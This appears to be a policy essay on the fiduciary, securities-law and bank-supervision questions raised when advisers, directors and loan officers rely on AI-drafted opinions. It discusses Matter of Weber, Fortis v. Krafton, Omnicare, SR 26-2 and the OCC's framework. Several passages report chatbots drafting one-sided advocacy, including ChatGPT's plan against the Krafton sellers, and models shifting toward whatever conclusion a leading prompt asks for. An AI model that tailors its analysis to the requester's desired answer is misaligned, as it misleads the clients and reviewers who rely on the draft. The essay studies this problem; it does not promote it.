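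The duty of care also requires that advice suit the client. The portfolios in Ross and Lo's experiment depended mainly on stated risk tolerance, so they would be hard to defend for a client who couldn't afford the losses.

The SEC can establish a violation of section 206(2), part of the Act's antifraud section, by proving that an adviser was negligent, though section 206(1) requires intent to mislead or something close to it. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under section 206, so they usually depend on the SEC, their contract or state law.

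### Brokers and pension trustees

Brokers who recommend investments to retail customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC also adopted in 2019. Its four parts cover disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. As JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Enhanced Standard of Conduct* explains, the care obligation requires "reasonable diligence, care, and skill". The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers and that it suits this particular customer. The obligation also covers a series of trades that may be excessive when taken together.

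The first requirement is easy to meet with an AI-drafted case for buying, since almost any ordinary share suits somebody. The second gives more protection because it makes the broker consider the particular customer. But the duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation and doesn't usually require monitoring the investment afterwards. If the growth assumption in the draft turns out to be wrong six months later, an adviser who manages the client's account should notice, but the broker may have no duty to check.

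The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires trustees of most private-sector pension plans to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, with the care and skill of a prudent person familiar with such matters. Good intentions don't excuse a trustee who lacks that knowledge, so trustees often hire experts.

Trustees can rely on an expert's advice only if they meet three conditions, which a federal appeals court set in *Howard v. Shay* (1996). They must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make sure that their reliance is reasonably justified.

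These conditions are a useful test for a model's draft. Trustees could check the model's qualifications by trying it on cases with known answers. The second condition is easier to evade, since a trustee could supply complete evidence and still tell the model what to conclude, which would meet the wording of the condition but defeat its purpose. The third condition addresses this problem, because a trustee can hardly justify relying on a conclusion that the trustee requested.

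### The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive technology

In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules meant to stop brokers and advisers from using predictive technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to look for such conflicts and eliminate them or neutralise their effect. Disclosure alone wouldn't have been enough, which made the proposal stricter than the ordinary duty of loyalty.

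The proposal defined the technology very broadly. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes part of the definition, which includes any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". Critics objected that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets, and freewritings.law (2025) calls the proposal extremely controversial.

The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the SEC doesn't intend to issue final rules and would need a new proposal to regulate later. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists another withdrawn proposal, on outsourcing, which would have required advisers to vet and monitor the outside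 firms they used for important functions. Those firms might have included AI suppliers.

The 2023 proposal would have required a firm to find and remove the bias if an adviser set up an assistant to favour the firm's own funds. The proposal would have done little about an adviser with no financial interest who asked a leading question, and it didn't apply to loan committees or company boards. The duties from *Capital Gains* and the 2019 interpretation remain in force, but advisers have no specific duty to search their software for conflicts.

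### When directors may rely on experts

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

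Shareholders can still challenge the protection directors get from relying on an expert. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), they can show, for example, that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, that they didn't do so in good faith, or that the company chose the expert carelessly and the directors were to blame. They can also show that the directors ignored an issue so obvious that doing so was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

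Boards buy fairness opinions largely because of *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors had approved the sale of the company at $55 a share in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without a valuation study. The court found them grossly negligent. Although it said the law didn't require a fairness opinion, boards saw how useful one would have been and began buying them routinely.

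A fairness opinion still leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose a buyer offers 450 for the equity in the earlier valuation example. That is more than the 429 the equity is worth at a 9% discount rate and 2% growth, but less than half of the 1,000 it is worth at 8% and 3%. The managers who supply the growth forecasts may want the deal, and the bank often earns most of its fee only if the deal closes. FINRA's Rule 5150 therefore requires banks to disclose such fees in opinions that public shareholders will see, and to state whether they verified the information the company gave them.

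### Whether a model can count as an expert

A model almost certainly can't count as an expert under section 141(e), because the section refers to a person with professional or expert competence. A board that typed the merger terms into a chatbot could argue that it had tried to inform itself, but it couldn't claim the statute's protection for relying on the chatbot's answer.

The board can still rely on a bank that used a model, because the bank is then the expert. It can also rely on its own finance chief, since the statute requires good faith for reliance on officers and employees but doesn't mention expertise. Oddly, directors can probably rely on a model's valuation if the finance chief presents it as a report, even though they would have no expert to rely on if they read the same text on their own screens.

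Good faith is the main limit on directors' reliance on an officer's AI-drafted report. Directors would find it hard to argue that they relied on a valuation in good faith if they knew that the finance chief wanted the merger and had told the model to support the price. Directors who never asked how the finance chief produced the valuation would be in a better position, unless the warning signs were obvious. So the statute gives directors some reason not to look at the prompt, although shareholders would be safer if directors did.

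### When an opinion misleads under Omnicare

An opinion can also create liability for the people who publish it. The leading case concerns Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing home residents. Omnicare said in the registration statement for a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive.

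In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Kagan explained that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it. Suppose a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market. If a rival has overtaken them without her knowledge, she hasn't made an untrue statement of fact. If she knows that they rank second, she has misstated her own belief.

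A sincere opinion can still mislead if it implies work that nobody did. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will usually assume that the company asked a lawyer. If it didn't, or if its lawyers disagreed with the statement, the statement may mislead by omission. But the company doesn't have to mention every doubt. For example, if six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's view.

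The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply these tests. Section 11 covers only registration statements, but the Court noted that the common law of misrepresentation follows similar principles, especially when the speaker has special knowledge that the reader lacks. People who give financial opinions usually have such knowledge.

### An opinion nobody held before the draft

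Both tests are harder to apply when a model produces the conclusion before anyone has formed a view. The table shows how they apply to four ways an analyst could produce a "buy" opinion.

| How the analyst produced the opinion | Does the analyst hold it? | Did the analyst do the work a reader would expect? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the draft without reading it | No | No |
| Asked for a case to buy, read it and agreed | Yes | Doubtful |
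| Made ten neutral requests and kept the only "buy" | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Compared cases for and against, then tested the assumptions | Yes | Yes |

The first test is whether the analyst believes the opinion when publishing it. An analyst who signs without reading fails this test, because nobody holds the opinion. But Kagan also noted that an opinion the speaker doesn't believe creates no liability if it happens to be right. An analyst who was persuaded by a one-sided draft passes the test, because the analyst believes the opinion.

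The second test works better for that analyst. A reader of "we believe the shares are worth buying" will assume someone weighed the reasons against buying. If the analyst asked only for reasons in favour, that is a material fact about the inquiry, and leaving it out could mislead the reader.

The third analyst's case nearly reverses Kagan's example of the seven lawyers. Nine drafts recommended "hold" and one recommended "buy", and the analyst published the one that recommended "buy". The comparison is imperfect because runs of one model aren't independent and the analyst may have had a good reason to prefer the unusual draft. An analyst who could explain that reason would have a much better defence.

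Precise language could increase the risk. Kagan observed that readers infer more research from a specific claim, such as having 1.3 million televisions in a warehouse, than from a general one about having enough stock. A model can write a price target of $47.30 as easily as "modestly undervalued", so a draft can imply detailed work that nobody did. Industry customs also affect what investors infer, and they may read less into the words "we believe" if they come to expect that banks draft most opinions with models. A firm can also protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion, as the label "the case for buying" does.

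Investors would still struggle to bring such a claim. They must identify particular facts about the inquiry that the firm left out, which Kagan called "no small task". Here the facts would be in a chat history that only the firm can see. In most private securities cases, investors also can't demand documents until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they would need to know about the prompt before they had any right to see it.

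### Matter of Weber: the same question, three answers

A New York court dealt with some of these problems in a family dispute. Michael Weber had left a trust for his son Owen, and it came to include a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The trustee, Owen's aunt, sold the property for $485,000 in January 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. He hired Charles Ranson, an expert on trustees' duties, to estimate the loss.

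In *Matter of Weber*, the judge, Schopf (2024), describes how Ranson assumed that a sale in 2004 would have raised $250,000 and estimated how much the money would have grown in a Vanguard index fund. He used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculations. At the hearing, he couldn't remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it reached its answers.

Schopf then asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on a second, and a little more than $951,000 on a third. None matched Ranson's figure. Schopf accepted that the differences weren't large, but thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

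The starting date was a bigger problem, and more consistent answers from the chatbot would not have fixed it. The trust took over the property in January 2008, more than three years after the date Ranson used. Copilot's first answer implies growth of about 8.6% a year. At that rate, $250,000 invested in January 2008 would have reached only about $736,000 by January 2021, $213,000 less than Copilot's first answer. This is only a rough guide because real markets were much less steady, but correcting the date changes the result over 70 times as much as switching computers did.

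Ranson's report also left out fund fees, taxes and the $485,000 that the trust received. These omissions all made the loss look larger, which suited the client who hired him. Copilot may have confirmed his arithmetic, but that couldn't show whether his assumptions were fair.

### What the Weber court decided

Schopf ruled for the aunt. Owen hadn't proved that she could have sold the property earlier, and without a breach of duty there were no damages to calculate. Schopf had also rejected Ranson's figures as speculative before he discussed AI, so the ruling didn't depend on Copilot.

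The judge nevertheless ruled that in future, lawyers must disclose any AI-generated evidence they want to use, and the court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it. In such a hearing, a judge considers whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Ranson had insisted that experts on fiduciary matters accepted chatbots for drafting reports, but he couldn't name a publication that supported this.

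The rule came from a county court that handles wills and trusts, and it doesn't bind other judges. It concerns what lawyers can present as evidence, not how fiduciaries can reach decisions. Schopf didn't decide whether a trustee or adviser breaches a duty by relying on a chatbot, and the aunt hadn't used one. He also didn't consider whether Ranson had worded his question to get a particular answer, since nobody knew what the question was.

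### Fortis v. Krafton: from a warning to a takeover plan

The chat is also missing in the second case, but more is known about what happened. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an earnout, a further payment that depended on the studio's later revenue. For every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, Krafton would owe the sellers $3.12, up to $250 million. Three executives would keep control of the studio, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified kinds of misconduct.

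In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) recounts that in May 2025, when the studio was about to release a new game, Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of about $192 million, roughly twice what Krafton thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover" and wrote that for a director this would even be a breach of fiduciary duty.

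On 2 June, his colleague Maria Park warned Kim that dismissing the executives probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be hard to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. He then asked what to do if the negotiations failed.

ChatGPT drew up a strategy for that situation. It suggested that Krafton take control of the rights to publish on Steam (an online game shop), tell fans that its priority was quality, and prepare legal materials. Krafton followed most of these suggestions. It locked the studio out of Steam, posted a message to fans on the studio's website, and on 1 July dismissed all three executives for planning to release the game too early.

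ChatGPT's first answer agreed with Park and was unwelcome to Kim, so it wasn't sycophantic. Kim then changed the question. He had first asked whether he could avoid the payment, and later asked for a plan to use against the sellers if they refused a deal. The resulting strategy was an advocacy draft, and a director who read only that document could have missed the earlier warning. The exact wording of Kim's requests might change this interpretation, but he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the first chat. The first answer is on record because Kim complained about it to Park in a Slack message.

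### What the Krafton court decided

In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement. She found that its reasons for the dismissals were pretexts and reinstated one of the executives, Ted Gill, as the studio's chief executive. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, and kept the sellers' right to extend it by a further six months. She did not decide whether Krafton owed the sellers damages, leaving that for a second phase of the case.

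In her decision, Will treated ChatGPT's strategy as evidence of what Krafton was trying to do, much as she might have treated a consultant's memo. The dismissals would have breached the agreement no matter who suggested them. She set no rule about AI and didn't decide whether it was careless to consult a chatbot or whether directors could rely on one. Kim's duties to Krafton's own shareholders weren't part of the case.

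The evidence may matter more to other companies than the ruling. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' conversations with AI tools may not be privileged if they don't involve legal advice from a lawyer. An opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the prompts. If the requester had kept them, they would help someone trying to show that the requester had set an opinion's conclusion.

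### Whether existing duties are enough

Some lawyers see no need for special rules because a person still has to answer for the opinion. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post about *Weber* on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that experts already have to explain their methods, so the court only needed to remind them to do so. On this view, an expert who calculates returns in Excel probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, and one who uses a chatbot should hand over the queries.

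*Krafton* supports this argument because ordinary contract law was enough to deal with a plan that a chatbot had written. The SEC's power to act against negligent advisers without proving intent also supports it. The 2023 proposal shows how hard it is to write a special rule for AI that doesn't also cover much ordinary office software.

The opposing argument is that liability doesn't work if nobody can see how the requester set the conclusion. A similar problem arose in *Weber*, which didn't involve AI. The aunt had taken trips to Cat Island at the trust's expense and testified that up to half of her time there was holiday. Schopf had doubts about her use of the property, but there were no travel dates, receipts or work logs, and Owen had to prove his case, so the judge felt unable to find against her. A client who suspects an adviser of asking a leading question would be in the same position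 as Owen if the adviser hadn't saved the prompt.

The comparison with Excel also has limits. A spreadsheet contains its assumptions and gives the same result when someone else opens it. A saved prompt may produce a different answer the next day, and it contains no record of how many other answers the requester threw away.

Existing duties already cover careless and self-interested advice, so the first side seems right about them, but the second side seems right about proof. Requiring advisers and boards to keep prompts and drafts would close much of the gap in proof without creating a new fiduciary duty. It would help a client less if the adviser asked a neutral question but the assistant's supplier had instructed it to be positive about companies. The adviser's records would look proper, and the client would have to show that a careful adviser would have tested the assistant before relying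 on it.

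## Bank model risk guidance and its exclusion of generative AI

A client who argues that a careful firm would have tested its AI assistant needs a standard for careful testing. American banks got an official one in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call this guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with a version that excludes generative AI.

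### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The models the agencies had in mind in 2011 were mostly statistical formulas. A typical one takes a borrower's income, debts and payment history and produces a probability of default. The formula may be wrong, or a bank may misapply a good one, such as by using a formula built on mortgage data for restaurant loans.

Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to develop models in a disciplined way that suited their intended use, and then to validate them. OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011) divided validation into three parts: an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's results with what later happened. The validators were generally supposed to be people who had neither built nor used the model.

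The guiding principle was "effective challenge". In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus grows with the loan book has little incentive to find fault, and one who can't follow the statistics lacks competence. The junior analyst at Merrill Lynch who saw no reason to own GoTo's shares was competent but had no influence over the published rating.

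Banks had good reason to treat SR 11-7 as more than advice, although the agencies called it guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

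The same two agencies issued the replacement, SR 26-2, with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The agencies relaxed the rest considerably. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026).

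The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, unless they have unusually many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. A footnote adds that they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's regulation on guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, makes the same distinction. Examiners can't criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but they can cite the guidance as an example of sound conduct when they criticise a specific practice that threatens the bank or its customers. An examiner could therefore still criticise a bank that never validates a formula it uses for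 billions of dollars of loans, but would have to explain the danger.

In another footnote, the agencies say the guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. They describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and add that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The guidance does cover simpler forms of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

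### Which parts of a loan file are still covered

Even without the footnote, a drafted opinion would have fitted the guidance badly. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates", and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The table applies this definition to the parts of one loan file. The answers are interpretations, because the agencies have not ruled on these examples.

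| Part of the loan file | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical formula that estimates the chance of default | Yes | It uses statistics to produce a number |
| A language model that estimates the same chance | No | It is generative AI |
| A statistical scorecard that uses a language model's rating of the managers | The scorecard is, but the language model isn't | The rating is an input to a covered model |
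| A spreadsheet that subtracts the borrower's debts from its assets | No | It is simple arithmetic |
| A drafted memo that recommends approval | No | It is generative AI, and a recommendation isn't a quantitative estimate |

The methods in the first two rows produce the same kind of number for the same decision. If a bank replaces its formula with a language model, the guidance no longer covers the estimate, even though the new method is harder to explain and its answer may depend on how someone phrases the request. This gives a bank that wants less validation work some reason to switch.

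The guidance can still apply indirectly to generative AI through the scorecard in the third row. The agencies list the quality of inputs among the sources of a model's risk, so whoever validates the scorecard should ask where the rating of the managers came from. In the earnings call test, one sentence about the purpose of a score changed the score, so a validator who knew of that result would want to see the prompt. But this check applies only when the opinion becomes a number in a larger calculation, not when a memo goes straight to the credit committee.

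### Checking the design when the request is part of it

A bank could still choose to validate its drafting tool as if the guidance applied. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine and document a model's main design choices, its assumptions, the data behind it, and the tests its developers ran. For a formula that predicts loan default, they can list every input and see how much weight each one has. A loan officer who wants a different answer from the formula has to change the borrower's recorded income or debts, which leaves a false figure in the file.

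A loan officer can change a language model's answer by changing the request. "Assess this borrower" and "show that this borrower can carry more debt" are different inputs, but the bank's model inventory may list only the software's name. Validators who approve the tool after testing only the first request learn little about how it responds to the second. If the bank doesn't save requests, nobody can tell afterwards which one the officer used.

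The bank also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Treating the officer's request as an ordinary input makes more sense than combining it with the language model and the standing instructions as a single model, because then every new request would create a new model to validate. If the request is an input, validation must cover the range of requests that officers actually make, including leading ones, just as a test of a default formula covers both rich and poor borrowers.

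The supplier usually keeps the training data and some of the standing instructions confidential. SR 26-2 recognises this problem for older vendor products, but the agencies still recommend that banks learn how such a product was designed and check that it performs well. Where the inner workings are hard to examine, they suggest benchmarking, which means comparing the product with another model. This could help with drafted opinions if both models receive a neutral request, but it would give false reassurance if both received the officer's slanted one, since all four leading models in the hospital test moved towards the requested result.

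SR 26-2 also recommends starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose. For a narrow scoring task, the bank should record that statement in its inventory rather than in the prompt.

### Comparing opinions with what happened

Outcomes analysis works well when a model makes many similar predictions and the results are soon known. If a formula gives each of 10,000 credit card customers a 2% chance of default within a year, the bank expects about 200 defaults and will notice if there are 400.

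Banks make far fewer large business loans, so a serious error can go unnoticed by chance. Suppose a bank makes 200 loans based on drafted memos that put each borrower's yearly chance of default at 2%, when the true figure is 4%. Based on the memos, the bank would expect four defaults in the first year, but the true rate gives an average of eight. The bank decides to investigate if it sees eight or more, because the chance of that many would be only about 5% if the memos were accurate. Even so, there is a 45% chance that it will see seven or fewer and not investigate. This calculation treats defaults as independent, but real defaults cluster in recessions, so several good years could pass before the error showed.

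Many memos don't contain a probability. If a memo recommends approval because the risk is "elevated but manageable" and the borrower defaults, the writer can say the word "elevated" was a warning. One loan's outcome is also weak evidence of whether its memo was slanted, because a reasonable loan can default and a borrower approved on a slanted memo can repay in full. Refusals are even harder to check, because the bank never learns whether a borrower it turned away would have repaid. A tool that leans towards refusal could therefore lose the bank good business for years without any visible error.

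Banks usually shorten the wait by testing a new model on old loans whose outcomes they know. SR 26-2 recommends testing on data from a different period for the same reason. But a language model's training data may include what happened after the old loans were made, as in the First Republic example. This can spoil the test, so the bank has to wait for the outcomes of new loans. By the time a five-year loan made in 2026 matures, the bank will have changed models several times since the memo was drafted.

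When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies suggest using outcomes to evaluate the quality of that judgment, an idea that carries over to AI-drafted recommendations. A bank could record each officer's drafted recommendations and compare them with results over many years. This would eventually show which officers' memos were too generous, but not whether the cause was an officer's optimism or the wording of their requests. A paired-prompt test can isolate the effect of the wording without waiting for any loan to mature.

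### Monitoring a tool whose users change

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. If house prices fall, for example, a bank rechecks the model it built when they were rising.

A drafting tool's output can change even when the market doesn't. The supplier may update the model, which can weaken one bias and strengthen another, as in the Auburn and Tulsa tests. Users also learn how to word their requests. Suppose an officer notices that memos get through committee more easily when the request includes "focus on the borrower's strengths". Even with the same software and the same borrowers, the whole department may be using the phrase six months later.

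The bank might notice that its share of favourable memos has risen from 70% to 80%. It couldn't tell from this figure alone whether borrowers had improved, the supplier had updated the model, or officers had found a way of wording requests that produces favourable memos more often. If it had saved each request with the model version used, it could rerun some of the older files to find out.

### Who can challenge a memo

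Model validators may examine the drafting software before loan officers start using it, and the credit committee usually examines the memo it drafts. Neither group ordinarily sees the officer's request to the software, so both could do their jobs well and still miss a request that steered the memo toward a particular conclusion.

The committee has the authority that effective challenge requires, since it can refuse the loan, and its members know credit. Their independence is less certain when their only detailed account of the borrower comes from the person who wants the loan approved. A second language model could criticise the memo at little cost, but it has no authority to require changes and may miss the same problems as the model that drafted it.

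SR 26-2 describes the danger better than its definition of a model would suggest. The agencies warn that a sound model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies or misuses it. They also tell banks to consider risk across all their models together, particularly where several rely on the same assumption. A growth forecast that is one percentage point too high is a small problem in one loan memo, but the same error may appear in hundreds if officers throughout a bank use the same assistant and the same popular phrase in their prompts.

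### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a document on the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The title comes from Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October. The OCC uses the term for everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers an ordinary chatbot that drafts loan memos, although AI researchers usually reserve it for a machine far more capable than any person.

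Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks and doesn't require them to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use its sixteen components to decide what to look at, and they should give more attention to more important uses of AI. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a slanted AI-drafted memo leads to a bad loan, the OCC regards that as credit risk to which AI contributed.

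Several components bear on who sets an opinion's conclusion. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists them:

- Before deploying a system, a bank may document what it is for, who may use it, and which data it may read. A research assistant that can open investment bankers' client notes would stand out in such a document.
- A bank's data governance may cover the new data that a system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. This gives an examiner a reason to ask whether the bank keeps its requests.
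- Some of the principles of model risk management may be "instructive", with adjustments for systems that give varying answers or that suppliers update continuously.
- The range, rigour and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is.

Nearly every item in the framework is something a bank "may" do, which follows from the framework's purpose but leaves an examiner who finds no saved prompts with no requirement to cite. The document also has separate components on testing and on internal audit and independent challenge, and an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into tiers of risk. Examiners apply all of these in proportion to a system's potential consequences, so their scrutiny of a drafting tool depends heavily on how they initially rank it.

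The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI assistance and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, a disclosure most banks could truthfully make about their loan memos.

### Whether a drafting tool is low-risk

The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. It suggests classifying a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, regardless of its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC writes that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

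This is clearly right for many drafts. A chatbot that tidies up meeting minutes can't do much harm, while a crude program with access to the payment system can send money to the wrong account before anyone notices. But "internal drafting" also includes writing a memo recommending that a committee lend $50 million.

Take an agent that makes 1,000 fee refunds a day, each of up to $500. If 1% are wrong and nobody recovers the money, it loses at most $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 working days. Now take an assistant that drafts 40 memos a year for loans of $50 million each. Suppose that slanted drafts lead the committee to approve just one loan that it would otherwise have refused, and that this loan has a 20% chance of defaulting and losing 40% of the money:

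Expected loss = $50 million × 0.20 × 0.40 = $4 million

The bank earns some interest, but the expected loss is more than three times the agent's worst year. The two would be roughly equal if slanted drafts misled the committee only about once every three years. These figures are invented, and different ones can reverse the ranking. An agent that can wire $50 million by itself is more dangerous than almost any memo, because no committee reviews the transfer first.

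The errors also differ in how easily the bank can find and undo them. Customers and accountants notice wrong refunds, and the bank can stop the agent the same day. A slanted memo looks like any other memo, and once the bank has signed a five-year loan, its own poor analysis generally doesn't entitle it to demand the money back. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and explainability among the factors for classifying risk, so an examiner could use the framework itself to rate some drafting tools as much riskier than the OCC's example.

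Human oversight is a less reliable guide to risk. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. A loan officer who requests a memo, reads it and signs it is in the loop, which would normally lower the risk level. But the same officer may have written "show that this borrower can carry more debt" in the request. To guard against leading requests, only review by someone who can see the request and didn't make it should count as oversight.

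A bank could avoid most of these difficulties by classifying each draft by the decision it supports. An assistant that tidies minutes and one that drafts memos for $50 million loans may run on the same software, but the second would belong in the same tier as the bank's main credit models.

### State supervisors and other countries

The OCC supervises national banks, but state agencies supervise state-chartered banks, which make up about 79% of the country's banks by number, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. Many state-chartered banks are small, and these are generally below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2, so the playbook may be the first official text on AI that their examiners bring to a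 visit. Small banks probably also depend more on their suppliers, because they have few people who could test a language model.

Several other countries published guidance similar to SR 11-7, according to *SR 11-7* by the software company MathWorks. Unlike the United States, some have since issued or proposed guidance that can cover generative AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted principles in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a system that produces words can still count as a model. In September 2025, Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline that names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline is due to take effect in May 2027. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and AI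 agents.

### The promised request for information

When the three American agencies issued SR 26-2, they announced that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming. It also quoted a spring OCC report that listed a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems with advanced AI.

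In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned. Even after publishing it, the agencies would have to collect the answers and draft a proposal before banks had anything to follow. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says banks are relying on their existing risk management frameworks in the meantime.

Examiners also have less room to raise the issue than they did a year ago. In August, the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards meant to focus supervisory criticism on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). A month later, the head of the OCC limited how many days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the stricter standards because of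 growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

The change in focus matters for drafted opinions because an unsaved prompt looks like a documentation problem until the loans go bad. It then becomes a material financial risk, but the prompt is already gone. An examiner could argue that large loans are at stake from the beginning, but would need some evidence that requests were slanting the memos, and the missing prompts would have provided it.

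### Whether the agencies should wait

Supporters of waiting can point out that the old guidance, SR 11-7, fitted language models badly. The article in American Banker argues that applying it rigidly to them created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption, and that the OCC was right to remove it. The technology also changes quickly, and regulators have suggested that this makes definitive guidance impractical (Stanley, 2026, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*). The experiments on financial prompts give this view some support, since models from the same period often responded very differently to the same pressure. A required test based on GPT-4o's weaknesses would already be out of date.

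Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). Even without new rules, an examiner who reviews a sample of loans, for instance, can ask how the officer prepared each memo.

The same American Banker article also argues against removing an ill-fitting framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI and what its effective challenge is, but the bank won't know what would count as a good answer. Stanley likewise maintains that banks have to confront the risks whether or not the agencies publish anything.

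Rapid change is a convincing reason to hold off on detailed technical rules, but a much weaker reason to hold off on record-keeping requirements. A requirement to save each request, the discarded drafts and the version of the model would have made sense for the systems of 2023 and would still make sense for those of 2030. If the agencies wait until 2028 to publish good guidance, banks can begin to test their assistants then, but they won't be able to recover the requests behind loans they made in 2026. Those loans may be the first to show whether the memos were too favourable.

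## Testing and controlling the direction of drafted opinions

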